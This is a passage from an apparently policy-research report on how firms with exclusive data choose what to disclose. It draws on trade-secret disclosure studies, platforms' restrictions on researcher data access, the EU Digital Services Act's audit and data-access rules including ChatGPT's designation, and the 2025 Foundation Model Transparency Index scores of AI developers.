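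A company with exclusive medical records might find that AI models trained without them make dangerous mistakes. Publishing that finding would help patients and also discourage competitors. If the company found that a model trained on public data was equally safe, publishing that would matter just as much to patients but would encourage competitors. The safety research published by a firm with a data advantage could therefore be accurate but a biased selection of what the firm knows.

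Verrecchia notes that models of this kind give conflicting results on competition. In some models of a firm facing a possible entrant, more competition encourages disclosure, while in some models of firms that already compete, it discourages disclosure. Theory alone can't settle how openness in AI would change if the market became more crowded.

### What companies did when the law protected their secrets

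The proprietary-cost model is hard to test because nobody can observe the cost directly. Earlier researchers often used the number and size of firms in an industry as a substitute. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, explain that this was unsatisfactory because, in theory, a concentrated industry can have either high or low proprietary costs. They also point out that a company that won't report each division's profits may be hiding a very good division from competitors or a very bad one from shareholders.

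Changes in the law offer a cleaner test, because a company rarely chooses when its state's law changes. Researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how disclosure changes in states that adopt a rule with how it changes elsewhere over the same period.

In *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, Glaeser (2018) used the different dates on which American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. He also measured each company's reliance on secrecy in two ways, from its annual reports and from later lawsuits. Companies that began to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information and voluntarily disclosed more nonproprietary information. Overall transparency still fell, because the extra disclosure didn't make up for the loss.

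Patents provide another test, because a patent application requires an inventor to publish how the invention works. *Secrecy and Patents* (2017) links the same Act to 38.6% fewer patents after one year, with smaller effects in later years. Firms seem to have published fewer inventions when secrets became easier to defend.

Other studies use the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a company stop a former employee from working for a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead the competitor to exploit the company's secrets (Callen, Fang and Zhang, 2020, *Protection of proprietary information and financial reporting opacity*). The company doesn't need a signed non-compete agreement or proof of bad faith. In a well-known 1995 case, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo employee, William Redmond, from working on the pricing, marketing and distribution of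 drinks at Quaker Oats.

Li, Lin and Zhang studied whether companies named their major customers. They chose customer names because a company certainly knows who its customers are, which rules out Dye's explanation for silence, and because the names matter more to competitors than to anyone else. After a state's courts adopted the doctrine, companies in that state disclosed less about who their customers were. The effect was stronger in volatile industries, in industries where new competitors threatened to enter, and among companies with less need to raise money from outside.

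Better legal protection makes companies more secretive, plausibly because it makes secrecy worth more. If departing employees can no longer take a secret to a rival, the company's own filings become one of the main ways it could still get out.

But protecting trade secrets can also lead companies to disclose more. Li and Li (2020), in *The effect of trade secrets protection on disclosure of forward-looking financial information*, studied the same doctrine between 1998 and 2011 and found that managers issued earnings forecasts more often and further ahead. They argue that a forecast alone doesn't give rivals enough to do harm. Knowing that people will buy more soft drinks, for example, doesn't help a rival much if it lacks the recipe. The effect was significant among companies with large market shares but not among those with small ones. This fits the explanation, since rivals should learn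 more about demand from a market leader's forecasts.

Callen and colleagues, by contrast, found that companies' financial reports became more opaque after courts adopted the doctrine, especially at companies with weak outside monitoring. The link to weak monitoring suggests that some managers used the change to escape scrutiny as well as to protect secrets.

These findings are compatible if companies can disclose more of one kind of information while disclosing less of another. Kim, Su and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Trade Secrets Law on Stock Price Synchronicity*, examined several kinds of disclosure together. After the adoption of trade secrets law, companies said less about customers and products but issued more earnings forecasts. To estimate the net effect, the researchers measured how closely each company's share price moved with other prices, reasoning that a price reflecting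 little news about the company will mostly follow the market. The prices moved more closely together, so investors were learning less overall. The companies also gained market share but had to offer investors a higher return, which made their capital more expensive.

The same substitution appears outside trade-secrets law. US regulators let public companies black out parts of important contracts if disclosure would help competitors. Griffin, Hong and colleagues (2022) found in *Survival of the most secretive* that when one company went bankrupt, research-intensive companies in the same industry blacked out more of their contracts, mostly the commercially sensitive parts. These companies offset this by giving investors more guidance about future performance. Companies that were short of outside finance did not significantly increase their redactions.

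Griffin and colleagues tested whether companies use redaction to hide trouble by following them for three years. Those that had redacted more later innovated more and faced less financial distress, which suggests that they were mainly hiding good news. Griffin and colleagues also cite work by Hui and others showing that some companies use the protection of secrets as a pretext for concealing bad news. Since regulators review these redactions and can demand changes, the result may not apply to a safety report that a company edits by itself.

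Merely disclosing that it has trade secrets can raise a company's risk of a cyber-breach. Michael Ettredge, Feng Guo and Yijun Li studied about 7,500 companies over nine years and found that about a third of annual reports mentioned trade secrets. According to the American Accounting Association, a mention raised the chance of a later breach by about 30% on average, even though the reports normally didn't say what the secrets were. An AI company could cite this as a reason not even to list its private datasets.

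Helping rivals does not always hurt a firm, however. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (2024) examines a reform that made patent applications widely accessible, after which firms cooperated more and charged higher markups. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2016), in *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*, studied American companies after price-fixing became riskier. The companies published more detail about their customers, contracts and products, which could help competitors coordinate without an illegal agreement, but became vaguer about their competitive environment, the subject most useful to antitrust regulators. Companies evidently consider who will read a disclosure, and they may be least willing to help regulators.

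None of this research separates data from other secrets. Trade-secrets law covers both data and designs, so the studies show how firms with secrets behave in general, but not whether firms with secret data behave differently from firms with secret designs. The customer names in the study by Li and colleagues are a kind of data, but they are very different from a training set of trillions of words.

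### From investors to the people at risk

Substitution seems the finding most likely to carry over to AI safety. It appears in several studies with different designs, and the motive is general, since a company that withholds one thing still wants to reassure people and so offers them something less sensitive. An AI company with valuable data might publish longer system cards and more test results while saying less about the data, and a transparency score that adds up many items could rise as a result. But more test results are a poor substitute for information about the data when someone wants to know whether a model learned from poisoned data.

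Companies are probably under less pressure to disclose safety information than financial information. Investors bear the loss if a company deceives them, so they demand a higher return from a secretive one. But an AI system may harm people other than the customer who bought it. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the patients suffer even if they never used it.

In the earlier example, suppose buyers reward only a quarter of a firm's safety because the rest of the benefit goes to other people. With an audit that costs 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If buyers also only half believe the auditor, it rises to 0.8, and four firms in five stay silent even though the audit is cheap and reveals no secrets. A confidential audit keeps a firm's secrets from rivals, but it gives the firm no reason to volunteer if nobody it depends on cares about the result.

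A hospital that could be sued over an AI system's mistakes has good reason to ask for an audit before buying the system, as does an insurer before covering it. Investors might also ask for one, and the studies of customer names and redacted contracts both suggest that firms keep less secret when they need outside money. But investors may be more interested in an AI company's revenue than in harm to third parties.

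Companies in an industry can also share an interest in withholding information. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why cigarette makers were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A maker of less harmful cigarettes could have won customers by publishing a comparison with other brands, but it would also have told smokers how dangerous its own product was. An AI developer with better safety results than its rivals faces a similar choice if publishing the comparison would alarm the public about every model, including its own.

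These are arguments for compulsory disclosure, which economists usually approach with caution. Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that if firms withhold information only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them to disclose wastes money. That conclusion is much less persuasive when people outside the sale would benefit from the information. Compulsion still has a practical weakness, because firms improve whatever the rule measures. After some American states published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals had a reason to avoid the sickest patients. An AI developer that must publish one safety score can likewise train its model to do well on that test, and an auditor without access to the training data would struggle to detect this.

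## How have platforms treated researchers who want their data?

For about twenty years, social media platforms have been deciding whether outsiders may study data that only the platforms hold. Several gave researchers free access and later withdrew it, so it is possible to examine what changed at each company in between. The data in these disputes are mostly posts, advertisements and counts of who saw them, which became valuable for training AI models only later.

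Researchers usually collect such data through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program request records in bulk. The alternative is scraping, in which a program reads a platform's web pages as a visitor would and copies their contents. A platform can close its API at any time, but it can only forbid scraping or make it difficult.

### Facebook's restrictions after 2018

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had collected Facebook data through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The quiz also took data from the profiles of the friends of people who took it, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Within weeks Facebook reduced outsiders' access to data through its APIs. Academics lost tools they had relied on, but Facebook had a good reason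 for the change, since the data had leaked through an academic.

Facebook worked with Social Science One, a group of academics, to release a large dataset about the web links people shared. Arguments over privacy delayed the release until February 2020. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the numbers did not match a report Facebook had published, and Facebook admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users. It blamed a technical error. Nobody has shown otherwise, but researchers had been using data they could not check against the original records.

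The NYU Ad Observatory, a New York University project, tried to collect data without depending on Facebook to provide it. In 2020 it asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. Facebook's public archive of these advertisements did not show how advertisers had targeted them. On 16 October, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to stop. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut them off from its official research tools.

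Facebook argued that the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and cited its $5 billion privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator. Two days later, Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. The researchers said the people who had not agreed were the advertisers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' own posts or information about their friends.

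Journalists and academics could also study Facebook through CrowdTangle, a tool the company bought in 2016 that showed how many likes, comments and shares public posts received. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, used it to publish daily lists of the ten best-performing links, which right-wing American commentators often dominated. In July 2021 Roose reported that the lists had annoyed some Facebook executives and that the company had broken up the CrowdTangle team. The company, by then called Meta, stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in early 2022 and closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

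Meta objected that CrowdTangle counted reactions to a post, not how many people saw it, so lists of top posts based on it were misleading. That criticism is fair, and the replacement, the Meta Content Library, does include view counts. But researchers have to apply to use it. Academics can still do so, but for-profit newsrooms, the kind of organisation that had published the embarrassing lists, are not eligible and so lost access.

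### Twitter and Reddit put a price on access

Twitter opened its API to researchers in 2006, and in 2021 it started a free academic programme that let each project collect ten million tweets a month. It earned more than $500 million that year from licensing data and related business, so giving data to academics was evidently compatible with selling them to companies at the time.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, later renamed it X, and ended the free programme in the spring of 2023. *Commission Decision* (2025), in which the European Commission fined X, describes the commercial plans that replaced the free programme. The last column below assumes that users write 300 million posts a day, a cautious reading of the Commission's "several hundred millions".

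| Plan | Price per month | Posts a researcher can collect per month | Time users take to write that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | None | None |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 | About 3 seconds |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million | About 5 minutes |
| Enterprise | From $42,000 | Negotiable | Depends on the contract |

A year of the Pro plan costs $60,000 and provides a tenth of the data that the academic programme had provided for free. Researchers told the Commission that the Basic plan was enough to outline a project but not to carry it out. More than a hundred projects stopped or stalled between April and November 2023, including some the EU was funding. Researchers who later regained access could not recover all the data they had missed, because platforms and users often delete disinformation and hate speech within weeks.

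Musk gave several reasons for the new rules, including that scammers were abusing the free API to run bots. In July 2023 he limited how many posts people could read, blaming heavy scraping. He was also thinking about AI. In April he had accused Microsoft of illegally training on Twitter data and threatened to sue, and that summer he launched xAI, which later trained its Grok models partly on posts from X.

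Reddit was open about wanting to be paid for its data. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told the New York Times in April 2023 that Reddit's collection of conversations was valuable and that he saw no need to give it to the world's largest companies for free. From July, heavy users of the API had to pay $0.24 per thousand requests. Reddit kept a limited free tier for non-commercial use, but in May it had cut off Pushshift, an independent archive that many academics used because it let them download Reddit's whole history.

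Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for content to train its AI models. Reddit said in its IPO filing that month that its data-licensing contracts were worth $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. A free archive of everything on Reddit would have undercut that business, no matter who ran it.

### X sues a critic

In 2023, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported 100 hateful posts by paying subscribers to Twitter (now X). That June, it announced that the company had failed to act on 99 of them. X sued CCDH at the end of July, accusing it of breaking X's terms of service by scraping posts, and of using someone else's login to reach data X had supplied to Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media for paying clients. X also sued the European Climate Foundation, which it accused of sharing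 the login. X sought tens of millions of dollars for the advertising it had lost after CCDH's reports.

In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case under a California law that protects people from lawsuits over their speech on public issues. He concluded that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had not sued for defamation. It wanted compensation mainly for what advertisers did after reading the reports, not for harm to its systems from scraping.

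In its lawsuit, X attributed its main loss to customers learning something unflattering, rather than to a rival learning something useful. Theory groups both under the cost of disclosure, but they are separate motives for withholding data. A company that sues will claim whatever damages are largest, so the case doesn't rule out that X was also worried about its data, but it is unusually direct evidence that X objected to the findings.

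X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case in autumn 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The court seems not to have ruled by the start of December. If X wins, researchers who break a platform's terms to collect data could have to pay for the consequences of publishing accurate results.

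### Meta's study of the 2020 election

Meta has also given academics more access than any other platform, though on its own terms. Before the 2020 US election it invited Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Stroud and Tucker picked 15 other academics, none of whom took money from Meta, though the company covered the costs of the research. The team registered its plans in advance, and the academics had the final say over the text of the main papers. Meta could object to publication only on legal or privacy grounds.

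The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, the team replaced consenting users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Outsiders could not have run this experiment with scraped posts or even broad API access, because only Meta could change what people saw.

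Meta's employees handled the raw records and ran the analyses, while the academics worked with the results and with data that Meta had stripped of identifying details. The academics could ask for any analysis they thought of, but they depended on Meta's staff to tell them which data existed. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think it should be a model for future work.

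In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the election, some of which reduced the spread of misinformation. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily made safer. The result may be right for those months but provide little evidence about an ordinary year. Outside researchers need Meta's permission again to repeat the experiment at another time.

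Meta accepted a great deal of potentially embarrassing scrutiny in this project. It could do so partly because no raw data left its control. This fits the argument that a confidential inspection is much less damaging to a company with exclusive data than publishing the data would be. But Meta also chose when the study would happen and whether there would be another.

### What European law gives researchers

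The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of this access compulsory. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, which include illegal content and harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. Article 40 gives researchers who study such risks two ways to get data.

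| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can get | What anyone can see on the service, in real time where possible | Records that the company does not publish |
| Who qualifies | Researchers without commercial interests, whether or not they belong to an institution | Researchers at a research organisation who pass an official vetting |
| Who decides | The company, under the Commission's supervision | The national regulator where the company has its EU base, most often Ireland's |
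| What a company can do about trade secrets | Reject an applicant who cannot keep the data secure and confidential | Ask the regulator to change the request, and propose an alternative |

The law addresses trade secrets mainly in the second route. A company has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a request, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must suggest another way of giving the researchers what they need, so it cannot simply refuse. According to the law's preamble, a company's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal. The preamble also mentions data vaults, which are secure systems where researchers can work with records without taking copies away.

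Researchers have been able to apply for vetted access to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act only since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). The Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had not approved any, according to Bruns's notes on her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

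Weller described high hurdles for applicants. They need a data management plan, must meet international security standards, and must apply separately to each platform if their project compares several. They also have to guess which records a company keeps, because the data catalogues that companies must publish by law have so far been superficial, Weller found. This gives a company with a data advantage another way to limit scrutiny, since researchers cannot request records they don't know exist.

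### The case against X

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law. Of that, €45 million was for misleading users about what X's "verified" badge meant, €35 million for a poor archive of advertisements, and €40 million for failing to give researchers public data.

X's obligations began on 28 August 2023, after it had closed the academic programme. For the first ten weeks, researchers could either pay or write to a general email address, which X had not told them they could use for this. X acknowledged that nobody applied. In November it introduced an application form, and researchers submitted 143 applications by the end of the year. X approved none of them before 26 January 2024.

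Three X employees reviewed researchers' applications for data alongside other work. The law allows researchers to use the data "solely" to study systemic risks in the EU, and X's instructions to its staff underlined that word. The Commission thought X applied this condition far too strictly. One successful applicant said they had written a proposal so cautious that it would be "impossible for X to reject", but X still asked them three times to confirm that the project would cover only election misinformation. Such rules affect which questions researchers ask as well as how many get data.

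X banned scraping without its written consent. The ban discouraged academics even when X took no action against them, because university ethics boards are reluctant to approve research that breaks a platform's terms.

In its defence, X argued that a business or a hostile government could pose as a researcher, and that large collections of public posts can reveal sensitive patterns or give competitors a commercial advantage. It cited EU and international rules on trade secrets. It added that scraping strains its servers and could cost it revenue from developers who would otherwise buy access. X also complained that the Commission had issued too little guidance, and warned that companies would stop doing more than the law requires if regulators held their past generosity against them.

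Some of these points have merit. Clearview AI did build a facial recognition system from photographs it scraped from social media, and automated requests do cost money to serve. The warning about past generosity also deserves serious attention, because a company that expects its voluntary offers to become permanent duties has a reason not to make them.

The European Commission's strongest reply was that X sells the same data. Customers of its commercial API receive posts in the same detail as approved researchers, and a hostile government or a competitor could easily afford the price. X rarely mentioned privacy or security when it rejected applications. Its standard rejection letters gave neither as a reason, and in them X invited applicants to look at its paid plans. The public version of the decision, which appeared on a US congressional committee's website, redacts how many applications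 X approved and rejected.

X has since agreed to a plan to give eligible researchers free access, speed up its decisions and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape public data. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to make these changes and must have the results independently audited. The board of national regulators found the audit measures, and therefore the plan as a whole, insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway in July 2026, after clarifying some points.

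X and Musk are trying to overturn the fine in court, and the US government has announced it will join them, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. EU judges have so far rejected challenges by Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando to being placed under the strictest rules, but both companies have appealed (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*). Those cases concerned which companies the rules cover, so they give little indication of how judges will rule on X's treatment of researchers.

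### Is privacy the real reason?

Platforms cite privacy more than any other reason for restricting access, and they have grounds for it beyond Cambridge Analytica. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches for researchers to study, with numbers in place of users' names. Journalists identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. In November 2022 the Irish data protection authority fined Meta €265 million after scraped details of some 533 million Facebook users appeared online. The fine gives Meta good reason to worry about any scraping, including by researchers.

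If privacy is a company's main reason for refusing researchers, the company should also refuse to sell the same data, accept safeguards that address the risk, and mention privacy when it turns people down. Facebook's 2018 restrictions do well by this standard because they also applied to commercial apps. X does badly on all three counts. Meta's Content Library does reasonably well because researchers work with the data inside a controlled system, but that system could also protect users' privacy if a newspaper used it. Reddit had one reasonable complaint, that Pushshift kept copies of posts after their authors had deleted them.

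The timing of the restrictions points to different motives at different companies.

| Restriction | Data sales around that time | Critical research around that time | Privacy problem around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook cuts back its APIs, April 2018 | None | Little that stands out | Cambridge Analytica, a month earlier |
| Facebook suspends the NYU researchers, August 2021 | None | NYU's work on political advertising | The 2019 settlement, still in force |
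| Twitter ends free access, spring 2023 | Paid plans replace it | Reports of more hate speech under Musk | Reports in January of leaked email addresses |
| Reddit charges for its API, July 2023 | Licensing deals from January 2024 | Little that stands out | Little that stands out |
| Meta closes CrowdTangle, August 2024 | None | Lists of the most popular links, since 2020 | Little that stands out |

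Data sales explain Reddit's behaviour best. They cannot easily explain Meta's, because Meta makes its money from advertising and does not sell its users' posts. Meta now has some reason to keep public posts from rivals because it trains AI models on them, but it began restricting researchers years before that. Critical research is the more likely explanation for the NYU suspensions and the closure of CrowdTangle, although platforms are criticised so often that nearly any decision will come soon after some critical study.

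X is the hardest case to explain. A company that only wanted to sell its data would have little reason to charge academics $42,000 a month, since hardly any can pay it. It could give them free access under a contract that forbids commercial use, as Twitter did while its data business was growing, and lose almost no revenue. X may have feared that free copies would leak to AI developers. It was also cutting costs severely, and its new owner disliked much of the research. Any of these reasons would have been enough to end free academic access.

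All of these companies had exclusive data both when they were open to researchers and when they closed, so having the data cannot be what made them secretive. Either the amount the data could sell for had changed, or the damage outsiders could do with them had. This suggests that scrutiny of an AI company is most at risk when a dataset becomes something to sell or starts to produce bad news.

Twitter's conduct in 2023 also fits the prediction that a company with a data advantage will publish its methods more readily than its data. It announced the new API prices on 30 March and published much of the code of its recommendation algorithm the next day, leaving out the training data and model weights. Musk had promised for months to release the code, so the timing may be a coincidence. Outsiders could now read how the system ranked posts in general but could no longer afford to collect enough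 posts to see what it did in practice.

### What compulsory audits disclose

The Digital Services Act also requires each of the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year, similar to the confidential audit described in economic theory. Auditors have a right of access to the company's data, premises and staff, and they judge whether the company has met each obligation. The company must then publish the audit report, its own risk assessment and its planned response. It may remove confidential information from the public versions if it sends regulators the complete ones and explains the cuts.

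*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) examines this year's documents, some of which companies had not published by 1 December. The clearest example of a useful audit concerns Pornhub, which again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. Auditors can evidently fault the clients that pay them, but the first bad rating did not change Pornhub's policy, so publicity alone may achieve little.

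Companies have more freedom in the risk assessments, which they write themselves. X acknowledged that AI makes it cheaper to produce fake sexual images, but treated this mostly as a problem with material made elsewhere. At the time, the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had produced such images. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell what share of the platform's AI-generated videos that was. Without knowing the share, outsiders cannot judge how well the labelling works.

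Scott and Jahangir also point out that the reports do not establish whether users are safe. An auditor checks whether a company has met its obligations, and a company can follow every procedure while its platform still does harm. Determining whether it does usually requires the underlying records, which the published documents do not include. Outsiders who doubt an auditor's conclusion can read the reasoning but cannot repeat the analysis unless they obtain the data under Article 40.

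### ChatGPT comes under the same law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms. They have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers will then have a legal claim to data from Reddit, three and a half years after the company cut off the archive many of them had used.

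OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, pay for annual audits and publish an archive of the advertisements it has begun to show in ChatGPT. It will also have to give researchers access to data under Article 40. These duties apply to the service, and separate EU rules on disclosing training data apply to the models behind it.

It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, far above the threshold, but many conversations do not involve a web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) compares the case to Snapchat, which the Commission regulates as a social network and not as a messaging service. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess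 along with those of search. They work for a consultancy that advises on such laws, and had already proposed ways to bring ChatGPT under the Act in 2023.

Tobias Mast, a lawyer at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, noted in early September that the Commission had called ChatGPT a "hybrid" service but had not yet published the rest of its reasoning. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026), he considers the classification defensible, since many people use chatbots to search. But he points out that lawmakers had in mind services that pass on other people's content, and a chatbot also writes its own. He expects other chatbots with search functions to be classified the same way once they have enough users.

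The right to public data may be less useful for studying ChatGPT than for studying X, because ChatGPT conversations, unlike posts on X, are normally visible only to the person having them. Researchers who want to know how often the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or which news sites it cites, will mostly need the slower route to internal data. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. That is hard to reconcile with Weller's statement that regulators had approved no applications, unless AlgorithmWatch had only applied.

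OpenAI could object to such requests by citing trade secrecy, but it would have to propose another way to provide the information. Its privacy objections would be much stronger than X's, because people tell a chatbot things they would not post in public. Researchers may have more success asking for counts, or for access inside a data vault, than for the conversations themselves.

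## What do AI companies publish about data, model design and safety tests?

The broadest comparison of what AI companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which American academics have produced since 2023. A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT or Claude, that people adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their flagship models. No newer edition seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, still relies on this one.

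### How the index scores companies

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and training methods, 30 concern the model itself, including its architecture and safety tests, and 36 concern its use after release. Some points are easy to earn. For data size, a company need only give a figure to one significant digit, such as 4 trillion tokens. GPT-4 scored zero on that indicator in the 2024 edition because OpenAI had published no figure, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024).

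Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their flagship model as of May 2025. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people separately scored every answer and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, and xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score of 14.

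The average had been 58 in 2024, but the comparison exaggerates the fall. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and many of the others became stricter. The index also added four companies, whose scores average 22. Among the nine companies that appear in both editions, the average fell from 55 to 49. The earlier rise, from 37 to 58, was also partly due to a change in method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same indicators as the first edition but had companies submit reports, which included information they had not published before.

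Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. It owned Facebook and Instagram throughout, so its exclusive data alone can't explain the change.

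### Companies withhold the design too

Twelve indicators cover data acquisition, meaning how a company got its data and what its largest sources were. Five cover data properties, such as size, languages and whether outsiders can inspect the dataset. Four cover model information, such as the model's size and architecture and any models it derives from. The table compares these with the indicators on testing and safety. Its last two columns separate the three best-known developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from the eight companies whose flagship models were closed.

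| Share of points earned | All 13 companies | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta (open-weight) | Eight companies with closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| Data properties | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Model information | 38% | 75% | 13% |
| Capabilities and tests of them | 40% | 50% | 28% |
| Risks and tests of them | 32% | 13% | 28% |
| Safety measures built into the model | 37% | 7% | 40% |

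The first column also includes IBM and AI21 Labs, which release their models' weights and disclose much more than the other open developers.

On average, the 13 companies disclosed more about their models' design than about their data, mostly because some of them release open weights. Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and architecture, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta could hardly have kept these secret. The companies with closed models could choose what to disclose, and they disclosed about as little about their models as about their data. Six of them, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for model information. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned three of the group's four points, and Anthropic earned the other.

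Most leading developers guard both their data and their methods, perhaps because they can't be sure which keeps them ahead. This counts against a simple version of the prediction that a firm with a data advantage will guard its data and share its methods.

Google declined to publish how much computing power it had used for training, saying that competitors could combine that figure with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data to work out its approach. By that reasoning, how much a disclosure reveals depends on what else is already public. A description of the training data would reveal more about an open-weight model than about a closed one, because competitors already have the open model's design. That might help explain why Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta publish so little about their data.

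Google also argued that describing its data sources could help someone poison them. That is a real risk, although outsiders who want to find poisoned data also need to know the sources. Anthropic gave one explanation for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected "competitive advantages and intellectual property". It did not distinguish between data and design.

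OpenAI and Anthropic were much more open about safety than about data and model design. Each earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% for safety measures. OpenAI earned 8% for data acquisition and nothing for data properties or model information. Companies with trade secrets similarly give investors more of the less sensitive kinds of information.

Most companies published much more about what their models could do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies released capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk tests when they released their models. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on whether their safety measures worked. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue. That reason would apply whether or not a company had exclusive data.

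Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests, so outsiders can't tell how much the overlap inflated the scores.

### Do companies that own large platforms publish less?

The index allows a rough test of the main question. Five of the 13 companies own, or belong to the same group as, a large consumer platform that produces data nobody else has. Google has its search engine and YouTube, Meta has its social networks, and xAI has X. Alibaba and Amazon have records of what millions of people look for and buy. The other eight are AI21 Labs, Anthropic, DeepSeek, IBM, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer.

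The last two columns below leave out the four companies that Wan and colleagues class as selling mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer).

| | Platform owners (5) | Others (8) | Platform owners without business sellers (4) | Others without business sellers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total score | 30 | 47 | 28 | 29 |
| Data acquisition | 20% | 38% | 21% | 10% |
| Data properties | 8% | 20% | 10% | 4% |
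| Model information | 30% | 44% | 38% | 20% |
| Risks and tests of them | 16% | 43% | 10% | 28% |

A company's products and customers seem to matter more to how much it discloses than whether it owns a platform. Platform owners score 17 points lower overall than other companies and disclose about half as much about their data. But when companies that sell to businesses are excluded, the gap in total scores almost disappears, and platform owners disclose slightly more about their data than the others.

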